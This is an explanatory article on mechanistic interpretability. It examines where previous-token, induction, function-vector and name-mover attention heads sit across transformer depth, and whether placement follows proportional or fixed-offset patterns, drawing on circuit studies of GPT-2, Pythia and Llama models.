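# Where attention head types sit in a transformer's depth, and whether inference passes through universal stages

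## What does it mean to say where in a model an attention head sits?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Nearly all are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. GPT-2, a model family from 2019 that researchers still use heavily because it is small and open, has 12 layers in its smallest version and 48 in its largest. Each layer contains several attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the text to another. Interpretability researchers, who study the internals of trained networks, have found that certain kinds of head appear in many models, in a typical order from the first layer to the last. A related proposal is that all language models process text in the same few stages as it passes through the layers. Both claims are about position,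 which is hard to compare between models with different numbers of layers.

### The parts of a transformer

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position keeps one vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to.

Each layer has an attention part, made up of heads that work in parallel, and an MLP part. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024), a head reads the residual streams at the current position and all earlier ones, computes a weight for each, gathers information in proportion to those weights, and writes the result into the current position's stream. The weights sum to one, so "attending to" a token means giving it a large share of the total weight. The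 MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) handles each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. The MLP feeds the vector at each position through a wide row of units called neurons and adds their combined output back to the stream.

Count the layers from 0 to L−1 in a model with L layers, and write $h_\ell$ for the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a layer then makes two additions:

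$$\hat{h}_\ell = h_\ell + a_\ell$$

$$h_{\ell+1} = \hat{h}_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the summed output of the layer's heads, computed from a normalized copy of $h_\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the MLP's output, computed from a normalized copy of $\hat{h}_\ell$. Some models deviate slightly. In Pythia, a family of open research models, attention and the MLP run in parallel (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024, *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*), so the MLP's input does not include the output of the heads in its own layer. After the last layer, an output map (the unembedding matrix) turns the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

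A head's position matters because each layer adds its output to the stream. What an early layer writes stays there for every later layer to use, unless a later layer cancels it. A head can use only the output of layers before its own, because all the heads in a layer read the same $h_\ell$. When a head uses what a head in an earlier layer wrote, researchers call this composition. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) calls a group of heads linked in this way a "circuit".

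### Four kinds of head, and how researchers label them

A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and copies information from it. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, so in the sequence "A B … A" it raises the probability that "B" comes next. A mover head copies a token from the context into the prediction. A suppression head lowers the probability of a token it attends to.

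Names for types of attention head describe behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by their copying alone, because fully analysing the weights becomes much harder in large models with MLPs. In practice, researchers score every head and choose a cut-off. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave each of 12 models a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once. A head's induction score is the share of its attention, during the repeat, that goes to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence. Because the tokens are random, ordinary word statistics can't be used to predict which token that is.

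The same paper also scores function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much of the right answer's probability this restored. The resulting score measures a head's effect on the model's output, so it has no common scale with the induction score, which measures where a head attends.

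Different scores and cut-offs can therefore pick out different heads in the same model. In 2023 Wang and colleagues labelled four heads of GPT-2 small as induction heads, three in layer 5 and one in layer 6. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) revisited the labels by ranking heads on a score. Its list included only two of those four heads, but all three of the heads previously labelled as previous-token heads. Any statement about where induction heads sit therefore depends on how they were identified.

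### Taking parts out, and reading the stream midway

The crudest way to learn what a layer contributes is to delete it. Deleting layer $s$ means skipping it, so the stream passes through unchanged and $h_{s+1} = h_s$. Researchers also call this zero ablation, because it replaces what the layer would have added with zeros.

Head ablation does the same to a single head while the rest of its layer runs as usual. The replacement value matters because a vector of zeros may be an input that later layers never received in training, in which case the damage comes partly from the unfamiliar input and only partly from the loss of the head. Yin and Steinhardt mainly used the head's average output over a dataset, but their findings held when they repeated the experiment with zeros and with the output of a randomly chosen other head. Later components also sometimes compensate for a missing one, as Ferrando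 and colleagues point out, so a small effect does not prove that the head contributed nothing.

To measure the damage, researchers usually compare the next-token probabilities of the altered model with those of the original. If the original gives token w the probability p(w) and the altered model gives it q(w), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

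KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and has no upper limit. Suppose the original model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The top prediction is the same, so accuracy does not change, but the KL divergence is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). This sensitivity is the reason to use KL divergence, but it also means that a higher value does not necessarily mean the model is broken.

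The logit lens applies the model's final output map to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, without removing any part of the model. This gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers were missing. The KL divergence between this prediction and the final one, computed at each layer, measures how much the prediction has yet to change.

The logit lens can miss information in middle layers, which may hold it in directions the output map is not suited to. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, compared the logit lens with a version that adds a learned correction at each layer. In two models of 32 billion parameters, with vocabularies of roughly 100,000 tokens, the corrected lens ranked the model's eventual token first about 20% of the time right after the first layer. The plain logit lens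 showed almost nothing until near the last layer. So when the logit lens finds nothing at a layer, that is poor evidence that the layer holds no information about the next token. The corrected lens may instead overstate what a layer holds, since its correction is trained to match the final output and may do some of the predicting itself.

### Relative depth and the two hypotheses

To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers usually express a layer's position as a relative depth. In a model with L layers, this is the layer's index, counted from 0, divided by L−1, so the first layer is at 0 and the last is at 1. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read values off bar charts, uses this definition but warns that two layers at the same relative depth may not perform the same computation.

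Other papers divide by L. This hardly matters for layer 5 of a 12-layer model, which moves from 0.45 to 0.42, but it can mislead for the last layers. The last layer is at 0.92 in a 12-layer model and 0.98 in a 48-layer model, so a head type that always occupied the last layer would seem to move deeper as models gained layers. Some papers, including Lombardo et al., also count layers from 1, so "layer 5" on its own can mean two different layers.

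As models get deeper, the position of a head type or stage could follow one of two simple patterns. Under proportional placement, it keeps the same relative depth, as one would expect if a deeper model did the same work in smaller steps. Under fixed-offset placement, it stays the same number of layers from one end of the stack, which would make sense if its work needed only a step or two of preparation after the input, or had to happen just before the output.

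Suppose a head type sits at layer 5 of a 12-layer model, with layers numbered from 0. Its relative depth is 5/11, or about 0.45. If it keeps the same relative depth in a 48-layer model, it will sit at about layer 21 (0.45 × 47). If it keeps the same distance from the first layer, it will sit at layer 5 again. If it keeps the same distance from the last layer, it will sit at layer 41, six layers before layer 47.

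| What stays constant | 12 layers | 24 layers | 48 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| Distance from the start | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Distance from the end | 5 | 17 | 41 |

At 48 layers the predictions are far enough apart that even a rough measurement should distinguish them, but with smaller differences in depth it may not. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) located the strongest previous-token head in each of three small models. The head is at layer 3 in a 12-layer Pythia model and at layer 5 in a 24-layer one. If the head stayed at the same proportional depth, it would be at layer 6 in the larger model, and if it stayed at a fixed distance from the start, it would be at layer 3. Layer 5 is closer to the proportional prediction, but I would not draw a conclusion from a difference of one layer when the third model, which is about the same size as the smaller Pythia, has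 its strongest previous-token head at layer 6.

Both hypotheses could be wrong. One part of the stack could keep a fixed size while another grows in deeper models, which is roughly what Lombardo and colleagues report for the phases they identify. *ReLoop-UME* (2026), a paper on models that embed images and text for search, locates the block of layers where relevant matches become distinguishable from irrelevant ones. The block spans layers 17 to 26 in two 28-layer models and layers 12 to 22 in a third model, Qwen3.5, and neither a fixed index nor a fixed fraction of depth fits both ranges.

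*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compares how attention is distributed over relative depth in 67 open models. Heads in different models have no one-to-one correspondence, so the paper groups them into ten bins by relative depth and measures how much attention falls in each bin, weighted by how much each head writes. This distribution correlates at 0.99 between two halves of the documents for the same model, and at 0.37 between models of different architectures. The measure combines all head types, so it cannot show where induction heads in particular sit, but the low correlation between architectures is a reason not to assume that relative depths correspond across all models.

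### Which number stands for a whole head type

Attention heads of one type rarely all sit in the same layer. In GPT-2 small, *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) counts 11 previous-token heads in layers 2 to 6 and 16 induction heads in layers 5 to 11. Giving a single layer for the induction heads therefore depends on how their positions are summarized. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) finds an exception in a small model with a compressed form of attention, where all five induction heads are in layer 12 and no summary is needed.

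The most common choice is the mean layer of the top-scoring heads. Yin and Steinhardt take the top 2% of heads by score, so the number of heads in the average depends on the model's size. That is one head in Pythia 70M (which has 48 heads), about three in GPT-2 small, and 24 in GPT-2 XL. An average over three heads can shift by a layer or more if one of them is replaced by another head.

A mean can also hide two clusters. If a 24-layer model has half its heads of some type at layer 4 and half at layer 20, their mean is layer 12, where there are none. If both clusters follow fixed-offset placement, then in a 48-layer model the early one stays at layer 4 and the late one stays three layers from the end, at layer 44. The mean moves to layer 24, and its relative depth goes from 0.52 to 0.51. Someone looking only at means would report near-perfect proportional placement, even though the relative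 depth of every head of this type has changed.

The first layer in which a type appears avoids that problem, but it can depend on how many heads the model has. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads and GPT-2 small has 144, so the larger model has many more chances for an early head to narrowly pass the cut-off, and the first appearance may be closer to the input for that reason alone. The spread from the first such layer to the last is sensitive to head count at both ends, but it does show overlap. In the GPT-2 small counts, layers 5 and 6 fall within both ranges.

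If every head type kept its own relative depth, the types would come in the same order in every model. But they could also keep the same order while their depths varied. Previous-token heads could come before induction heads in every model, at layers 1 and 2 in one and layers 10 and 30 in another, and both placement hypotheses would still be false. Even order is often only a tendency. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) compared heads that mainly carry the intermediate step of a two-step question with heads that mainly serve the final answer. The median layer was 23 for the first group and 31 for the second, a gap that randomly relabelling the heads would seldom produce (p = 0.016). Yet the groups overlapped so much that the paper describes a shift in depth and rejects a clean separation.

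## Why must some heads come before others?

Some pairs of heads must appear in a fixed order. An induction head can find its target only if another component has already written the information it needs into the residual stream. If that component is a head, it must be in an earlier layer. The same constraint applies to each consecutive pair of heads in a longer chain.

### Three ways for one head to use another

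Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out the forms that composition can take. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value at each position:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of $q_i$ with the key of every position up to $i$, and the softmax function converts these products into attention weights $A_{ij}$. The head then adds $\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_O v_j$ to the stream at position $i$, where $W_O$ is a fourth learned matrix. The queries and keys determine which positions the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from them.

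An earlier head's output can feed into a later head's queries, keys or values. In Q-composition, the earlier head has written to the position the later head attends from, which changes the keys that this position's query matches. In K-composition, it has written to a position the later head might attend to, which changes the queries that this position's key matches. In V-composition, it has changed the information the later head gets from a position it attends to.

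V-composition is the simplest because it only moves information twice. Two heads that each copy from one token back act together like a single head that copies from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Q- and K-composition are more complex because they change the attention pattern itself.

A model with one layer of heads and no MLPs has no composition and amounts to a large table of three-token patterns. One of its heads might learn that "keep", followed later by "in", makes "mind" more likely. The head computes where to attend separately from what to copy, so if it has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay". Such a model can learn which tokens go together, but it cannot apply the general rule that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again.

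### The induction circuit

Induction heads implement that rule, and the standard mechanism requires two heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is A B … A, and the model has to predict what follows the second A.

1. At the position of B, a previous-token head attends one position back and copies information about A. B's stream now contains both "this token is B" and "preceded by A".
2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer forms its query from the token A.
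3. That query matches the key at B, because the key picks up the "preceded by A" part of the stream. The induction head therefore attends to B.
4. The induction head copies B's identity into the stream at the second A, which raises the score of B as the next token.

A little algebra shows why the first step has to come first. Leave out normalization, position information, the MLPs and anything that earlier heads write at the second A. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the vectors with which the two tokens enter the model, and let $P$ be the product $W_O W_V$ for the previous-token head. Once that head has run, B's stream is $e_B + P e_A$, and the induction head's score for attending from the second A to B is

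$$(W_Q e_A)^\top W_K (e_B + P e_A) = e_A^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, e_B \;+\; e_A^\top W_Q^\top W_K P\, e_A$$

The first term depends on the pair of tokens, so it can only reflect pairings from the training data. The second term compares A with itself, and it can be large for any token if the matrix $W_Q^\top W_K P$ gives high scores to matching tokens. But this term exists only if $P e_A$ is already in the stream when the induction head reads it.

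Elhage and colleagues tested this account on a two-layer model without MLPs. Its induction heads still worked on random tokens repeated three times. The weights were also consistent with the account. In every induction head, the matching and copying matrices both had strongly positive eigenvalues, as expected of matrices that map a token towards itself.

The measurement of composition in that model needed a correction. To estimate K-composition from the weights, the researchers multiply the later head's query-key matrix by the earlier head's output-value matrix and compare the size of the product with the sizes of its factors:

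$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} \rVert \, \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert}$$

A bug in the original code had hidden most composition between heads, other than the kind that produces induction heads. The corrected figures show that two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is the smallest version of the mechanism, and even this tiny model had learned a slightly larger one.

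### A minimum layer and nothing more

In a standard transformer, an induction head can form no earlier than layer 1, the second layer, because it uses the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Among the 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, every model with more than one layer formed induction heads, and no ordinary one-layer model did.

One-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways, so the same paper's experiment with a modified architecture is better evidence. The researchers let each head blend the key at each position with the key at the position before:

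$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $\alpha$, which $\sigma$ maps to a value between 0 and 1. The blend supplies the information "preceded by A" without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models became markedly better at predicting later tokens from earlier context, an improvement they otherwise lack, and deeper models improved sooner in training. An induction head evidently needs information about the preceding token, and an ordinary transformer needs a second layer to provide it.

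The supplier can also be a head other than a previous-token head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports evidence of another route in GPT-2, which adds information about each token's position to the stream. An earlier head attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's position. The induction head then shifts that position one step forward in its query and so attends to B. This route uses Q-composition and works only in models that keep position information in the stream. The general rule is therefore that some supplier comes before the induction head, and that supplier is usually a previous-token head.

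The rule also applies only when one head uses another's output. A previous-token head can sit in any layer if no induction head uses its output, so finding both types in layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 small does not violate the rule.

A minimum of layer 1 is almost useless as a guide to relative depth, because layer 1 has a relative depth of 1 in a two-layer model, 0.09 in a 12-layer model and 0.02 in a 48-layer model. Trained models also have induction heads well above this minimum. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes two heads in a 40-layer model that pass the same test for induction, one in layer 7 that helps translate between English, French and German and one in layer 21 that copies text literally.

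### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced a longer chain in *Interpretability in the Wild*. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other 99.3% of the time, and the right name's score before the softmax was 3.56 higher on average. To solve the task, it would be enough to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

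The researchers worked backwards from the output using a method called path patching. They ran the model on the sentence, but replaced what one head passed directly to a chosen target with what that head would have passed if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If Mary's lead over John fell sharply, the head mattered to that target. They first found the heads that feed the output, then the heads that feed those, and finished with 26 of the model's 144 heads, grouped into seven classes. In their notation, 4.11 is head 11 of layer 4, with both numbers counted from 0.

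The circuit first detects that "John" is repeated. Three duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10 and 3.0) attend from the second "John" to the first and write information about the first one's position. Meanwhile, two previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy information about the first "John" to the next token, "went".

Four induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9 and 6.9) then attend from the second "John" to "went". Path patching showed that these heads depend on the previous-token heads through their keys, as in the A B … A example. It showed no significant effect through their queries, where the position-shifting route would have appeared.

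An induction head would normally make "went" more likely at this point, but that doesn't help here. The later heads in this circuit use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John" and to detect that the name is repeated. Wang and colleagues did not establish how this works. They call heads 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" induction heads because their attention to "went" is weak or shared with other tokens.

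All this information is now at the second "John", but the model makes its prediction at the last token, "to". Four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for subject) move it there. On average they give the second "John" 0.51 of their attention, and they read what the duplicate-token and induction heads wrote there (V-composition). Their output at "to" then enters the queries of the next class of heads (Q-composition) and turns those heads' attention away from "John".

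The S-inhibition signal has two parts, the position of the first "John" and the name itself. By feeding in versions with either part altered, Wang and colleagues found that Mary's lead was close to

$$2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

where each variable is 1 if its part of the signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 if the name is an unrelated one. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name.

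In the last step, three name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from "to" to the earlier names, with 0.59 of their attention on "Mary" on average, and copy the name they attend to. Two negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names but lower those names' scores, so they count as suppression heads. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the prediction and so limit the loss from confident mistakes.

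The researchers found the last class when they checked whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all three known name movers at once, and to their surprise Mary's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads had made up for the loss, and the researchers used an arbitrary threshold to label eight of them backup name mover heads (9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9). Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers, and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers John's score.

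GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so dividing each layer's index by 11 gives the relative depth.

| Class | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0, 3 | 0.00–0.27 |
| Previous-token | 2, 4 | 0.18–0.36 |
| Induction | 5, 6 | 0.45–0.55 |
| S-inhibition | 7, 8 | 0.64–0.73 |
| Name mover | 9, 10 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Backup name mover | 9, 10, 11 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Negative name mover | 10, 11 | 0.91–1.00 |

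The table is weaker evidence for an orderly progression than it looks, because the method guarantees part of the order. Path patching looks for heads that affect the heads already found, and a head can affect only later layers, so previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads had to appear in that order. The order is looser between two classes when neither feeds the other. For example, duplicate-token head 3.0 comes after previous-token head 2.2, and negative name mover 10.7 shares a layer with name mover 10.0. The real empirical finding is the spacing between the classes, which was measured in only one model.

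### How the two accounts have held up

The induction circuit has held up well. In a February 2023 update to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, one of the original researchers noted that several groups had reproduced the general results. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists both circuits among the early work that extended this kind of analysis to language models.

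The evidence for the indirect-object circuit was mixed from the start. When Wang and colleagues kept the circuit and replaced the other heads' outputs with averages, Mary's lead was still 87% of its original size. But if the circuit were complete, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should leave similar leads. For some combinations of heads, the two leads differed by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original lead of 3.56, so the model uses something that the circuit leaves out.

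The account correctly predicts a mistake. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" too should confuse it. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model wrongly preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect (0.4%). This supports the role of duplicate detection but provides little evidence about which heads do the detecting.

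It is less clear how far the circuit generalizes. Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates and one trained model, whereas Barez and colleagues recommend checking that a circuit survives paraphrases and changes of random seed. In a brief look at GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, again only a few heads fed the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names. The 2026 projection-kernel ranking recovered only two of the four induction heads, which puts some of the labels in doubt but does not change which layer any head is in.

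*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) assumes the established roles of the name mover and S-inhibition heads, so it shows that those roles are still in use but does not test them independently. It also reports that GPT-2 small gets only 79.7% of the paper's prompts right. The gap from 99.3% may come largely from scoring, since it is easier for "Mary" to outscore "John" than to outscore every other token in the vocabulary, but the prompts may also differ.

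### Why dependence does not fix the spacing

The longest chain in the indirect-object circuit runs from a previous-token head through an induction head and an S-inhibition head to a name mover. Each head uses the output of the one before, so the chain needs at least four layers. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the previous-token head could sit anywhere from layer 0 to layer 8, and the name mover from layer 3 to layer 11. In a 48-layer model, the ranges would be 0 to 44 and 3 to 47. A model could fit the chain into its first or last four layers, or spread it out evenly. The required order is therefore compatible with both proportional and fixed-offset placement.

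The MLPs may account for some of the gaps. Wang and colleagues found that removing any single MLP after the first had little effect, but removing them all together turned Mary's lead of 3.56 into a deficit of 1.1. The heads evidently rely on processing that the four-link chain leaves out, so the true minimum may be more than four layers.

Theoretical results on depth have the same limitation as the four-layer count. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (2025) credits Sanford and colleagues (2024) with identifying logarithmic depth as a key constraint on the computations that transformers can emulate within a sequence. Such a constraint concerns how many layers a computation needs, and a model with more layers than that can still arrange the steps across them in many ways.

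A long gap between heads also has no obvious disadvantage. A head's output stays in the stream, so an induction head can use it one layer later or thirty. But the stream has limited space. Elhage and colleagues estimate that in a 50-layer model, the layers before layer 25 contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also saw hints that some heads and neurons clear out old information. Such crowding would favour short gaps, but we can't infer from it how short they should be.

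The start of the chain is just as unconstrained. A previous-token head needs only the tokens and their positions, which are available before layer 0 runs. Elhage and colleagues even found a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the current token or the previous one. Yet the two previous-token heads in the indirect-object circuit are in layers 2 and 4. At the same relative depths in a 48-layer model, they would be at about layers 9 and 17. Dependence between heads would allow them to be there or to stay in layers 2 and 4. If deep models do keep these heads near the input, there must be another reason, perhaps that a head's output is available to more later layers when the head is near the input.

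## Where do previous-token and induction heads sit as models get deeper?

An induction head needs only one layer below it, so it could sit in any layer after the first, and its position in a deep model has to be measured. Since 2022, researchers have located previous-token and induction heads in models of 2 to 48 layers. Both types usually appear in the first three-quarters of the stack, and previous-token heads tend to come first. But their positions vary so much between model families that neither placement hypothesis fits every family.

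### Scoring heads by where they attend

The usual scores measure attention alone. As before, let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. In a text of $T$ tokens, numbered from 1, a head's previous-token score is the average share of its attention that goes one position back:

$$S_{\text{prev}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T} A_{i,\,i-1}$$

For induction, take the repeated random sequence of Yin and Steinhardt, with $N = 50$. The token at position $N+i$ repeats the one at position $i$, so an induction head should attend to position $i+1$:

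$$S_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{N+i,\,i+1}$$

Each head's score is an average over 1,000 random sequences. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.014.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* uses a ratio called selectivity, which compares a head's attention to the target positions with what an even spread would give them. With $T$ tokens in the context and $k$ target positions, the paper defines it as

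$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to target positions}}{1/(T-k)}$$

The paper's test sequences have 256 tokens, so by this formula a previous-token head could score at most 255, but the reported values go up to 98 million. The actual calculation presumably divides by the attention each head gave to other positions, which is close to zero for a nearly perfect head. In that case, a head with 99.99% of its attention on the previous token would score ten times as high as one with 99.9%. The "strongest" previous-token head in a model may therefore differ very little from the second strongest.

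Attention scores also leave out half of the original definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, which requires an induction head to raise the logit of the token it attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, the paper found a few heads that attend like induction heads but lower that token's logit, and attention scores count these as induction heads. Since they appear only in the deeper models, they could shift the measured position of induction heads as depth increases, even if the true induction heads stayed at the same relative depth.

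### Early sightings

In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that two-layer models without MLPs consistently developed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often only one of each. He then replaced the heads' attention with idealized patterns. Exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the previous-token head. A simple induction pattern recovered about 65%, and another 10% when it could also match two tokens in a row. In these models, the previous-token label therefore describes a head's attention almost completely, and more fully than the induction label does.

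In a two-layer model, the previous-token head has to be in the first layer and the induction head in the second, at relative depths of 0 and 1. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, used the paper's two-part definition to search for induction heads in larger public models. In GPT-2 and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo, most candidates appeared from around the middle layers onward. His two examples were in layer 21 of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL (relative depth 0.45) and layer 12 of the 32-layer GPT-Neo 2.7B (0.39). The paper's own two examples are in layers 7 and 21 of a 40-layer model (0.18 and 0.54). All four heads were chosen as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of where the average induction head sits.

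A further problem is that width and the number of heads increase with depth in the paper's own series of larger models, which runs from 4 to 40 layers. The width of the residual stream is 128 times the number of layers, so the 40-layer model is ten times as wide as the 4-layer one, and it has 1,600 heads instead of 32. If induction heads changed position along this series, the cause could be the width, the number of heads or the depth.

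### The twelve-model comparison

Yin and Steinhardt ran the broadest comparison of head depth, scoring every head in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, which have between 6 and 48 layers. In general, the top 2% of induction heads were in the early-middle layers, and the top 2% of function-vector heads were slightly deeper.

The paper plots the mean layers without stating their values, so its result is only qualitative. It still counts against the strictest form of fixed-offset placement. A head in layer 2 of a 6-layer model is early-middle, but in a 48-layer model, keeping the same distance from the input would put it near the start, and keeping the same distance from the output would put it in layer 44. Anything between a strict fixed offset and exact proportionality remains possible. For instance, induction heads could move to layer 12 of the 48-layer model, a relative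 depth of 0.26, and still count as early-middle.

Written out for a prompt with shuffled answers and a correct answer $y$, the function-vector score is

$$S_{\text{FV}} = P(y \mid \text{head's output replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{head's output unchanged})$$

where the replacement is the head's average output on intact prompts for the same task. Yin and Steinhardt used 37 tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples in each prompt.

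The induction and function-vector scores mostly select different heads. In seven of the twelve models, the top 2% of heads on each score had none in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two groups are related, since function-vector heads in most models ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

This correlation matters when researchers remove heads to find out what they do. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy (accuracy on a task shown by a few examples) about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced it much more, and the gap widened with model size. Induction heads had more effect on another measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. So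 the importance of induction heads for a given task could change even if they kept the same relative depth in every model.

Yin and Steinhardt speculate that function-vector heads may sit deeper because their computation is more abstract. Their training results allow another explanation. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Heads stay in the same layer throughout training, so if the deeper induction heads were the most likely to turn into function-vector heads, the two groups would end up at different average depths even if neither type needed to be at a particular depth. Checking this would require knowing which layers the converting heads are in.

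The top-2% rule always selects some heads, even if a type has barely formed. Function-vector scores were very low in Pythia 70M and Llama 2 7B. This weakness matters for shallow models, because the only one with fewer than 12 layers is the six-layer Pythia 70M. The rule picks a single head there, and its position may mean nothing.

In another experiment, they added the summed output of the function-vector heads to the stream one third of the way through each model, which is layer 2 of 6 or layer 16 of 48. In every model except Pythia 2.8B, this recovered most of the accuracy lost to shuffled examples. The result does not show that the heads themselves sit at a fixed fraction of depth. Whatever enters the stream remains available to later layers, so many other early insertion points might have worked too.

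### Copying tokens and copying whole words

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) divides induction heads into two kinds. Token induction heads attend to the next token to be copied and copy only that token. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a word, which may be split into several tokens as "waxwing" is, and copy information about the whole word.

To find them, the researchers wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens is followed by a continuation, and then repeated the random tokens so that the continuation was due again. In a corrupted version they replaced the first half of the prompt, which left the model with nothing to copy. They then inserted a single head's output from the intact prompt at the last repeated random token, and measured how far this raised the probability of the missing continuation:

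$$S_{\text{token}} = \text{mean}\left[P(r_1 \mid \text{head restored}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted})\right]$$

$$S_{\text{concept}} = \text{mean}\left[P(c_2 \mid \text{head restored}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the first token of a random continuation, and $c_2$ is the second token of a real word or name. The researchers insert the head's output just before the model produces the first token. If that output also makes the second token more likely later, it probably carries information about the whole word.

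Feucht and colleagues applied both scores to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Concept heads clustered in the early-to-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more likely to appear late. Individual heads do not always follow this pattern. In Llama 2 7B, the third-ranked token head is in layer 11, before one of the concept heads in layer 13.

The late token heads seem to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's early-middle induction heads, especially since both studies included Llama 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. The results may differ because the studies scored heads differently. The corrupted prompt no longer contains the continuation, so a later head cannot find $r_1$ by attending to it. To score well, a head must itself write information about $r_1$ that the rest of the model can turn into a prediction, and heads near the output are well placed to do that. In Llama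 2 7B, the token-copying score and an attention-based induction score had a correlation of 0.63, low enough that the two could pick heads at different depths.

Ablation supports the division into two kinds. When Feucht and colleagues replaced the top token heads' outputs with averages, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate words. Doing the same to concept heads damaged performance on translation and the synonym and antonym tasks, but did not affect surface-level copying. With 32 token heads disabled, the model paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. Disabling token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia 6.9B.

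All four models have 32 layers, so the study cannot show how the positions of previous-token and induction heads change as models get deeper. It does show that "induction heads" can include groups that sit at different depths, so their average position could shift just because the proportions of those groups changed.

### Large differences at the same depth

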